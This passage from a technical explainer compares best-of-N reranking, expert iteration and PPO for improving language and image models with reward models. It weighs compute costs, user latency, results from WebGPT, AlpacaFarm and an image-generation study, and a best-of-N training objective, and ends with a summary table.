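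The larger the training run, the more prompts it takes before training saves GPU time over best-of-16. In Bhatnagar's study, one image took 1.75 seconds on an A100 GPU and best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds, almost all of it spent generating images. At those speeds, 1,000 GPU-hours of training equals the extra GPU time that best-of-16 uses on about 134,000 prompts. The model's developers put its training at about 2,000 GPU-hours, so the break-even point was about 267,000 prompts. A more efficient training method would have lowered it to roughly 36,000.

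Expert iteration took longer than PPO in AlpacaFarm. Generating 16 answers to each of 20,000 instructions (320,000 in total) took about four hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, and fine-tuning took up to another hour. PPO reached its best performance in under two hours, after 40 to 80 steps of 512 answers each, or at most 40,960 answers. Expert iteration is easier to set up and less likely to fail, so it may still take less of a developer's time.

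Reranking also makes users wait. A service can generate the 16 answers in parallel, so the delay is roughly the time to generate the longest answer and score all 16. But the service can't display an answer while the policy is still generating it, because the standard reward model scores only complete answers. Lambert says companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, where customers pay for the extra computation.

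Developers can rerank with less compute by drawing more samples for the prompts where they help most. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) first draws a few answers to each prompt in a batch to estimate how widely the scores spread, then uses those estimates to divide the remaining samples among the prompts. In tests on 12 combinations of language model and reward model, this matched an even split that used 20% more samples. Drawing about a sixth fewer samples is useful to a large service, but it doesn't change the comparison with PPO much.

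### Reranking a policy after PPO

A developer can train a policy with PPO and then rerank its answers, but reranking may no longer improve them after PPO.

In an early test, reranking gained more than reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) describes a 175-billion-parameter model that browsed the web to answer questions, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, people preferred that answer to a single one from the supervised fine-tuned model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model helped slightly without reranking, but combining the two was hardly better than reranking alone.

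*WebGPT* suggests several reasons for reranking's advantage. Sampling many times let the model visit more websites and judge the results afterwards, a benefit specific to browsing. Reinforcement learning also needed tuning, while reranking did not. A more general reason is that the reward model had trained mostly on answers from the SFT model and from best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on answers from the reinforcement learning policy. If so, labelling some of the PPO policy's answers and updating the reward model with them should make reranking after PPO more useful.

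Bhatnagar's results are more encouraging. The accuracy figures below use the study's main measure, which counts an image as correct only if both automatic judges accept it.

| | One image | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 77.8% |

Reranking added 17.5 points to the original model and 9.8 to the trained one. If the gains from training and reranking had added up fully, the combination would have reached about 85%. The reranking model was different from the reward model used in training, which may have helped, since it could reject mistakes that the training reward had encouraged. Reranking with the same reward model that supplied PPO's rewards selects for the same errors again.

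How much reranking can add also depends on how training changes the variety of the answers. Bagirov and colleagues' coding model solved more problems on the first try after reinforcement learning but fewer in 128 tries. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that training models to write programs that draw pictures improved the best score at every number of samples tested, although the advantage shrank as the number grew. By extending the trend, the study estimated that the original model would need between a million and 100 million samples to catch up, compared with the hundreds or so that others had reported for mathematics. An extrapolation that long is very uncertain, but the original model clearly would not overtake the trained one at any practical number of samples.

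Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that only the trained image model could solve in up to 128 attempts, and three that only the original could. The original model solved half of those 20 when given 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly made rare successes common, though for a few prompts it may have produced solutions that sampling alone would not.

A developer who knows in advance that the policy's answers will be reranked can train for that. Balashankar and colleagues' transformed rewards are one way. Another is to maximise the best reward in a group of answers, but a service that reranks 64 answers can seldom afford to generate 64 for every training prompt. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, estimate the best of N from a much smaller group. They assume that the highest scores follow the upper part of a normal distribution, and predict

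best of N ≈ μ + cσ,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the top part of the group, and c depends only on N and on how large that part is. For N = 64 and the top quarter, c is about 2.2. If the top four of 16 answers have an average score of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the predicted best of 64 is about 2.65. Training then raises this prediction instead of the average reward. On instruction-following tasks, it gave better best-of-N results than GRPO with the same number of training answers.

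### Gains, costs and failures by use

The table compares the uses on the figures above. AlpacaFarm's ranges cover its simulated and human results, and UltraLM's gains are on AlpacaEval.

| Use | Gain in win rate | Cost | Access needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 6 to 8 points in AlpacaFarm; 11 to 15 for UltraLM | N − 1 extra answers and N scores for every query | The policy's answers; no weights | The policy never samples a good answer, or a large N finds an overrated one |
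| Expert iteration | 1 to 5 points in AlpacaFarm | N answers per training prompt, then fine-tuning; nothing extra per query | Ability to fine-tune the policy | The policy learns only part of what reranking gains |
| PPO | 10 to 11 points in AlpacaFarm; 6 for UltraLM | Training and tuning runs; nothing extra per query | The policy's weights and memory for four models | Over-optimisation, or slow learning when scores barely differ |
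| PPO, then reranking | Little more than reranking alone in *WebGPT*; 10 points more accuracy than training alone in Bhatnagar's image study | Both of the above | Both of the above | Less variety to choose from, and the same reward errors count twice |
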